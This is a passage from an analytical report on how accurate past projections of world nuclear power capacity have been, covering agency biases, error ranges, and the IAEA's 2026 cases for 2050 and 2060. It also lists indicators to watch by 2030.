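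Hinkley Point C gives slightly more support to the idea that the understatement was deliberate. In 2007, nine years before the plant was approved, EDF promised a time to completion that was too short by a factor of more than two. Relative to the time remaining, this error was larger than in any of EDF's later estimates. But in 2007 EDF also had to guess how long the government would take to approve the plant. Proving that a company misled anyone would require internal estimates that differed from the published ones.

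Strategic announcements can also make a projection too low. Owners of unprofitable reactors have a reason to announce closures, since the threat may persuade a state to help them. In its 2019 projection, the EIA expected four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania to close. They kept running without state support, but rising electricity prices may be the whole reason. Still, projections based on company announcements will reflect the companies' motives, whether those favour a high figure or a low one.

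The largest errors, those of the 1970s, came mostly from projecting reactors that nobody ordered and from overestimates of electricity demand by forecasters with no particular stake in nuclear power. Optimism or deceit about construction projects cannot explain these errors.

Comparing publishers is a way to test whether institutional interest biased the projections. The IAEA and the Uranium Institute existed partly or wholly to promote nuclear power, but the IEA and EIA did not. The table gives their projections for world capacity in 2020, using the midpoint of the IAEA's range.

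| Publisher | Published in 2000 (GW) | Published in 2004 or 2005 (GW) | Change (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (middle of range) | 410 | 466 | +56 |
| Uranium Institute | 395 | – | – |
| IEA | 323 | 382 | +59 |
| EIA | 303 | 411 | +108 |

The bodies with a stake in nuclear power published higher figures, by about 90 GW on average in 2000 and 70 GW in 2005. Institutional bias would explain this, but people who know an industry well may also have better reasons for confidence in it. The higher figures from 2000 were closer to the outcome, whether or not Japan's idle reactors are counted, while those from 2005 were further from it.

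Interest explains much less about why the figures changed. All three agencies in the table raised their projections by 56 GW or more within five years without changing their purpose. The EIA, which has no mandate to promote anything, raised its figure the most. The agencies consult one another and read the same news, so a shared change of mood is a more likely cause.

The solar industry wants high projections as much as the nuclear industry does, but Walburga Hemetsberger, then head of the lobby group SolarPower Europe, told Energy Monitor in 2020 that all analysts, "including ourselves", had underestimated the growth of solar power. This suggests that self-interest is not the main influence on projections. Jesse Scott of Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, suggested in the same article that analysts had thought of solar panels as traditional energy engineering, when the industry behaved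 more like consumer electronics. On that view, analysts made opposite errors about solar and nuclear power partly because they expected both to grow at similar, moderate rates.

Forecasts with an agenda can still be accurate. Marvel and May warn in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* that many energy forecasts serve political or social aims, and that projections of rapid growth in demand can help make the case for new power plants. They also note that only one of the 1970s forecasts of American energy use in 2000 came close. Amory Lovins wrote it to show that the country could run on renewable energy, not to predict anything.

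Reliance on national plans explains errors in both directions better than the other motives do. In 2000, just after China announced a pause in reactor orders, the EIA expected far too little growth there. Ten years later, governments in the region had ambitious plans. China had drafted a goal of 70 GW for 2020, and Japan wanted nine new reactors by then, which together would have added about 73 GW. The IAEA's 2010 low case had capacity in the Far East growing by 70 GW over that period, not counting South Korea's plans. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the agency did not publish its reasoning for each country. But it suggests that even in its low case, the IAEA assumed governments would carry out nearly all their plans.

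This explanation leaves open why experts trusted the plans. Governments' nuclear plans had a poor record by 2010, so discounting them would have been reasonable. Forecasters who rely on official plans can bring the planners' optimism, and sometimes their pessimism, into a projection even when they share neither.

Unforeseeable shocks also produce errors in both directions. Marvel and May think models fail mostly because of events outside their assumptions, such as the oil crises or the arrival of shale gas. Elder and colleagues do not claim that anyone could have foreseen how cheap solar panels and batteries would become. They add that modellers gave biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture prominent roles that now look optimistic, so overestimating a favoured low-carbon technology is not unique to nuclear power.

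Shocks explain less than publishers sometimes imply, because a forecaster can allow for events without knowing their dates. Three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) set back nuclear programmes in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. If such accidents happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within a 20-year horizon is:

1 − e^(−20 × 3/56) ≈ 66%

Three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and newer reactors may be safer. But a 20-year projection that allows for neither an accident nor good news that might offset one implies 20 years without an accident, an assumption that has usually been false. Fukushima cannot explain most of the error in the IAEA's 2010 low case for 2020, and shocks alone would not make an agency revise its projections in the same direction for years.

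### Where the critics and defenders stand

Researchers who oppose nuclear power wrote the two academic studies that find most fault with nuclear projections. Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, told pv magazine in 2019 that nuclear power's problems included "disastrous economics", unresolved waste and the risk of terrorism. *Evaluating nuclear power's suitability for climate change mitigation* (Präger, Breyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that nuclear power is incompatible with renewable energy systems. Its co-authors include von Hirschhausen and Steigerwald, who also co-wrote the Böse paper, and Hans-Josef Fell of the Energy Watch Group, who had previously accused the IEA of trying to show that renewables could not replace fossil fuels and nuclear power.

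None of this makes their data wrong, and Lopez and colleagues published theirs in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. But because the two groups did not work separately, their agreement is weaker evidence, as is agreement among the agencies. The two groups' concern about influence is also reasonable. *Questioning Nuclear Scale-up Propositions* (Böse, Wimmers and colleagues, 2024) points out that scenarios meant only to explore possibilities can still sway decision-makers or help someone promote a technology.

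The IEA did not respond when Energy Monitor asked about Teske's findings. It generally maintains, as in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), that none of its scenarios is a forecast. It also says in a commentary that its exploratory scenarios do not aim at any particular outcome or assume that governments will meet their aspirations. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, defended the agency in 2020 by arguing that it analyses existing policies and could not have known that countries would strengthen them. His argument works well for solar power, which new policies helped, but not for nuclear power in the 2010s, when the IEA's central scenario projected growth and output stayed flat.

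The agency also has critics on the other side. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (2026) criticizes the IEA for assuming, in every forecast in its 2024 outlook, that countries would carry out their plans to move away from fossil fuels. Criticism from both sides does not necessarily show that the agency is neutral. Both complaints could be justified, because an agency can assume too much progress on climate policy and still expect too little solar power.

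The World Nuclear Association thinks the net zero scenario contains too little nuclear power. Reactors supply 8.5% of the world's electricity in 2050 in the 2025 version, compared with 9.1% in 2024, and the association calculates that a 10% share would take about 1,260 GW rather than the scenario's 1,079 GW. LUT University's researchers say the same of solar power. The IEA's highest figure for 2050 in the editions they studied is 15.5 terawatts, while their own model gives 63.4 terawatts. Neither criticism is evidence about past errors, because each compares one figure for 2050 with another.

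## How should today's projections be read in light of the record?

A uranium supplier planning for 2050 has to work with today's projections, whatever caused the errors in the old ones. One option is to assume that they will be about as inaccurate as past projections were when looking the same number of years ahead. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*.

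### From past errors to a range

The analyst starts by collecting the percentage errors of old projections and grouping them by horizon, so that ten-year errors stay separate from two-year ones. Within each group, the analyst finds percentiles such as the 10th and 90th, which enclose the middle 80% of the errors. The last step applies those percentiles to the new projection for the same horizon:

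actual value = projected value / (1 + error)

If the middle 80% of an agency's ten-year errors ran from −10% to +25%, a new ten-year projection of 500 GW would have a range of 400 GW (500/1.25) to 556 GW (500/0.90).

This basic version carries over any past bias. If the old projections were mostly too high, most of the range will be below the new projection. Kaack and colleagues also tried a version that re-centres the range on the new projection, and a simpler one that draws a bell curve around the new projection using the standard deviation of the past errors.

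Researchers fitted a bell curve to the errors in U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) projections up to 2002 and used it to put ranges around later projections. They tested the ranges on the 2003 to 2014 editions of the EIA's Annual Energy Outlook, for 18 quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. The EIA's own highest and lowest scenarios contained the actual value only 14% of the time, and the bell curve did significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity. Correcting for past bias usually made the central projection worse, so a history of high projections is a poor reason to expect the next one to be too high.

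Nuclear power was not among the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues considered even their 30 or so errors per horizon a very small sample, and they stopped at 12 years because longer horizons had too few errors. The EIA now publishes the standard deviation of its errors, as they recommended. But its longest-range figure for nuclear power comes from only two editions with almost identical errors, so a bell curve based on it would be far too narrow.

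### A rough range for 2050

There are even fewer world projections. The calculation needs a single figure, so the table below applies seven past forecast errors to 843 GW, the midpoint of the IAEA's 2026 range for 2050. The old IAEA figures are also midpoints, except the 1975 figure, which is the reference case. Actual capacity includes idle reactors, and results are rounded to the nearest 10 GW.

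| Past projection | Years ahead | Projected ÷ actual | 2050 capacity if the same error recurs (GW) | Share of projected growth delivered | 2050 capacity if the same share recurs (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA 1975, for 2000 | 25 | 10.3 | 80 | 8% | 430 |
| IAEA 1980, for 2000 | 20 | 3.8 | 220 | 18% | 480 |
| IAEA 2000, for 2020 | 20 | 1.04 | 810 | 71% | 710 |
| IEA 2000, for 2020 | 20 | 0.82 | 1,020 | – | – |
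| EIA 2000, for 2020 | 20 | 0.77 | 1,090 | – | – |
| IAEA 2005, for 2025 | 20 | 1.25 | 670 | 21% | 490 |
| EIA 2005, for 2025 | 20 | 1.06 | 790 | 52% | 630 |

The first method gives a range of 80 to 1,090 GW, which is too wide to be useful. The low end is also implausible, because it would mean closing most of the existing fleet and building almost nothing. A large part of the capacity projected today already exists, whereas nearly all the capacity projected in 1975 had yet to be built, so the whole figure was open to error.

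Leaving out forecasts from the 1970s and 1980 gives a range of 670 to 1,090 GW for 2050, close to the IAEA's own range of 641 to 1,045 GW. But past percentage errors probably understate the uncertainty now, because they come from a time when forecasters expected little change. In 2000, they expected capacity to change by less than a fifth in 20 years, while the midpoint for 2050 is more than double today's capacity.

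The last two columns deal with this by applying the error only to growth, starting from 396.8 GW, which includes suspended reactors. They give 430 to 710 GW, and four of the five results are below the IAEA's low case. But this method can't use the two projections from 2000 that expected a decline, so it leaves out the clearest underestimates and is biased downwards.

The seven cases amount to about three independent episodes, because agencies that publish in the same year share much of their information. Three episodes are too few to estimate a meaningful 10th percentile. The IAEA has no past errors to use for its 2060 projection, which looks 34 years ahead.

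### What the 2026 cases consist of

Separating existing plants from new ones in a projection avoids some of these problems, because past forecasters made different errors about each. Hunt reports that the IAEA's high case includes 1,017 GW of new plants by 2060, and its low case 521 GW. Subtracting these figures from the projected totals gives the existing capacity that would still have to be running.

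| By 2060 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity still running (GW) | 175 | 267 |
| New plants (GW) | 521 | 1,017 |
| Total (GW) | 696 | 1,284 |
| New plants per year, 2026–2060 (GW) | 14.9 | 29.1 |

An IAEA economist told reporters that 70% of current capacity would still be running in 2060 in the high case. That is 264 GW, which leaves a remainder of 3 GW that could be rounding. If the suspended reactors also return, the share would have to be nearer 66%.

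The figures for the low case are harder to reconcile. The economist said that almost two-thirds of today's reactors would have closed, leaving roughly 145 to 150. To supply 175 GW, those reactors would have to average about 1.2 GW each, compared with 0.9 GW today. The remaining reactors would mostly be newer and larger, but probably not that large. If suspended reactors supply up to 20 GW of the total, as a similar remainder in the 2025 edition suggests, the average falls to about 1.05 GW, which is more believable. Uprates could account for the rest.

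Keeping 70% of the fleet until 2060 would mean running many reactors to ages well beyond any yet reached. At the end of 2025, two out of three reactors had already run for more than 30 years and 45% for more than 40, according to *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*, a Xinhua news agency report by 刘 and 孟 (2026). Even if every reactor that was 30 or younger at that point survives to 2060, about a third of today's capacity would have to come from reactors more than 65 years old. Reactors that closed in 2025 were 48.7 years old on average, according to the World Nuclear Association.

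The assumption may still be right. The association finds no general decline in reactor performance with age, and forecasters in 2000 expected too many closures. The low case, in which more than half of current capacity disappears, could repeat that mistake. Past errors give some reason to think the low case includes too few old reactors, and more reason to doubt the projected number of new ones.

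### How fast utilities would have to build

World Nuclear News reported in 2025 that the industry had added an average of 5.9 GW a year over the previous five years. The low case requires two and a half times that rate for 35 years, and the high case almost five times. The high-case average is slightly below the mid-1980s record of about 31 GW a year. The World Nuclear Association's *Assessment of overall global nuclear capacity* implies a slightly higher record of about 33 GW, perhaps because it uses gross capacity.

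Projected capacity grows faster in the middle of the period than the averages suggest. The World Nuclear Association's 2040 figures, 535 GW in the low case and 692 GW in the high case, imply the following growth, net of closures.

| Period | Low case (GW per year) | High case (GW per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2040 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| 2041–2050 | 10.6 | 35.3 |
| 2051–2060 | 5.5 | 23.9 |

In the 1980s, the fastest decade so far, capacity grew by 18.5 GW a year. The low case therefore has a precedent, but the high case would require capacity to grow almost twice as fast in the 2040s, while builders also replaced closed reactors. Such a rate is physically possible, since the world economy is much larger than it was in the 1980s, but the industry has not come near it for 40 years.

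### Up to about 2032, and after

The next few years are much easier to project. Even recent Chinese reactors took five or six years from first concrete to grid connection, so few reactors begun in 2027 will open before 2032. Until then, the plants already under construction largely set the upper limit on new capacity.

The World Nuclear Association expects those plants to add 54 GW gross by 2030 and another 28 GW by 2035. The 2030 figure allows a rough check of the IAEA's range for that year, which is 425 to 445 GW in the 2025 edition of its projections.

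| Component | Net capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Operating at the end of 2025 | 377 |
| Added in China in the first half of 2026 | +3 |
| Under construction and due by 2030 | +51 |
| Closures at the 2024 rate | −15 |
| Total at the end of 2030 | c. 417 |
| Total if every suspended reactor restarts | c. 437 |

Reaching even 425 GW would require builders to finish on time and owners to restart some idle reactors, unless closures slow down. Reaching 445 GW would take almost every restart and hardly any closures. Since more than a third of reactors under construction were already late in mid-2025, the upper half of the range looks unlikely. Three forecasts made since 1987 for three to five years ahead were 3% to 7% too high. A similar error now would mean roughly 405 to 420 GW, rather than the IAEA's midpoint of 435 GW.

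After 2032, the outcome depends increasingly on reactors that nobody has ordered yet. Reactors now under construction could supply about half of the low case's net growth to 2040 but only a quarter of the high case's. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) tracks nearly 313 GW under construction, planned or proposed, according to MEED's *Nuclear tripling target hinges on delivery*. Even if companies completed all of it, the IAEA's low case for 2060 would need about 208 GW more from projects that don't yet exist, and its high case about 704 GW. Some gap is normal so far ahead, but it means the later figures rest on judgement rather than on a list of projects.

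Small modular reactors, which the IAEA defines as reactors of up to 300 megawatts, make that judgement harder. Hunt puts their share of new capacity at 28% (about 284 GW) in the high case and 23% (about 120 GW) in the low case. The low case would need 400 reactors of 300 megawatts each. In the 2025 edition's low case, they made up only 5% of new capacity by 2050, or 16 GW. The ten extra years explain part of the increase, but the experts have evidently also become more confident.

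Only the first few small reactors are running or under construction, so there is no useful record of how late or expensive they tend to be. Comparing them with other new designs, such as the EPR and AP1000, suggests delays of about five years or more for the first units, while treating them as factory products suggests that costs will fall quickly as production grows. It is not yet clear which comparison fits better. Without any small reactors, the IAEA's totals for 2060 would fall to about 576 and 1,000 GW, though the drop would be smaller if some buyers ordered large reactors instead.

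### Workers, suppliers and money

*Meeting the moment*, published by the NEA in July 2026, gives a much wider range for 2050, with four scenarios of 347, 619, 883 and 1,324 GW. The lowest is below today's capacity because closures in OECD countries outweigh new plants. The second, called Current Trends, is 22 GW below the IAEA's low case, although the IAEA says its low case also continues current trends. A supplier who treats the IAEA's low case as the worst outcome would be ignoring two lower scenarios from a closely related agency.

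S&P Global's *OECD highlights challenges for nuclear power in assisting net-zero transition* (2026) lists supply chains, staff and finance as the outlook's main barriers to rapid growth. Companies in many OECD countries have built few reactors in the past 25 years and have lost suppliers and experience. The NEA recommends planning programmes of reactors instead of one project at a time, which would give suppliers and workers a reason to prepare for more than one plant.

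The financial gap is easier to measure. OECD countries invested about $12 billion a year in new nuclear plants over the last decade. They would need to average $68 billion a year in the 883 GW scenario and $143 billion in the 1,324 GW scenario, with spending approaching $200 billion a year during the 2030s. The NEA thinks much of the money must come from private investors, who would want governments to carry some of the construction, market and political risk.

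Existing plants also need decisions soon, because more than 50 GW of OECD capacity is not licensed to keep running until 2040. Renewing licences is probably the cheapest way to avoid the lowest scenario, and US experience since 2000 suggests that many owners will apply if their plants make money.

### Have conditions changed?

Past errors are a good guide only if the conditions that produced them persist, and there is a serious argument that they don't. Slow growth in electricity demand caused roughly half of the error in the 1975 projections, and demand is now growing quickly. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* projects growth of more than 3.5% a year for the rest of the decade. ANS's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility* reports that consumption in advanced economies is rising after 15 years of stagnation, partly because of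 artificial intelligence and data centres.

Potential buyers and lenders have changed too. According to ABC News, Grossi told the UN General Assembly that technology companies want reliable, carbon-free power. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank have become more willing to engage with nuclear power, which could help countries that cannot finance a plant themselves. Many governments have also moved from closing reactors to supporting them.

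Construction has also picked up. By the World Nuclear Association's count, work began on eleven reactors in 2024 and another eleven in 2025, and only 2009 and 2010 had more starts in the past 40 years.

The IAEA gave similar reasons for optimism in 2008, though, and its low projections from that period proved too high. After the last burst of construction starts, world capacity hardly grew for a decade, partly because of Fukushima. Rising electricity demand doesn't guarantee new reactors either. In 2025, world electricity generation grew by 2.7% but nuclear generation grew by only 1%.

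The new conditions have also had little effect on most of the reactors now being started. All eleven begun in 2025 were in China and Russia, where state companies were already building before American technology firms or development banks took an interest. If policy, lending and data centres make a large difference, the evidence should appear in other countries.

Those countries account for much of the gap between the IAEA's low and high cases. In the low case of its 2025 edition, the IAEA projected that Central and Eastern Asia would supply about 80% of the world's net growth to 2050, while capacity in North America and in northern, western and southern Europe would shrink by 39 GW. In the high case, capacity in those two Western regions would grow by 167 GW. The two regions make up almost half of the difference between the world totals.

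### What to look for by 2030

The following observations would help show whether conditions really differ this time.

| Measure | Recent figure | What would support the case for change |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 377 GW at the end of 2025 | At least 425 GW at the end of 2030, without a change in how agencies count idle reactors |
| World generation | 2,850 TWh in 2025, by the IEA's count | About 3,279 TWh in 2030 |
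| Construction starts | 10.1 GW in 2024 | About 17 GW a year for the low case or 30 GW for the high case |
| Starts outside China and Russia | None in 2025 | Several a year, including in North America and Europe |
| OECD investment in new plants | $12 billion a year | A clear rise towards $68 billion |
| Small modular reactors | The first few units | Repeat units that cost less than the first and open close to schedule |

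The generation figures come from ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). The IEA's projected growth of 429 TWh would require about 59 GW of extra capacity running throughout 2030 at the present average capacity factor. That is slightly more than all the capacity now under construction and due by then, so the projection also depends on restarts or better performance from existing plants.

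The figures for construction starts follow from the IAEA's totals for 2040. If capacity is about 427 GW in 2030, it has to grow by 11 GW a year from 2030 to 2040 in the low case and by 26 or 27 GW a year in the high case. Replacing closed reactors adds roughly 6 GW a year in the low case and 3 GW in the high case. Since construction takes years, starts would have to approach these combined rates by about 2030.

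Capacity in 2030 will mostly show whether builders finish reactors they began before attitudes to nuclear power recently changed. Construction starts outside China and Russia are a better test of the new conditions, because a utility that has poured the first concrete has usually committed billions of dollars, while governments and banks can easily reverse an announcement or a change of policy. If such starts are still rare in 2030, few countries outside China and Russia will have new reactors before the late 2030s, and the IAEA's high case for 2040 will be almost impossible to reach.
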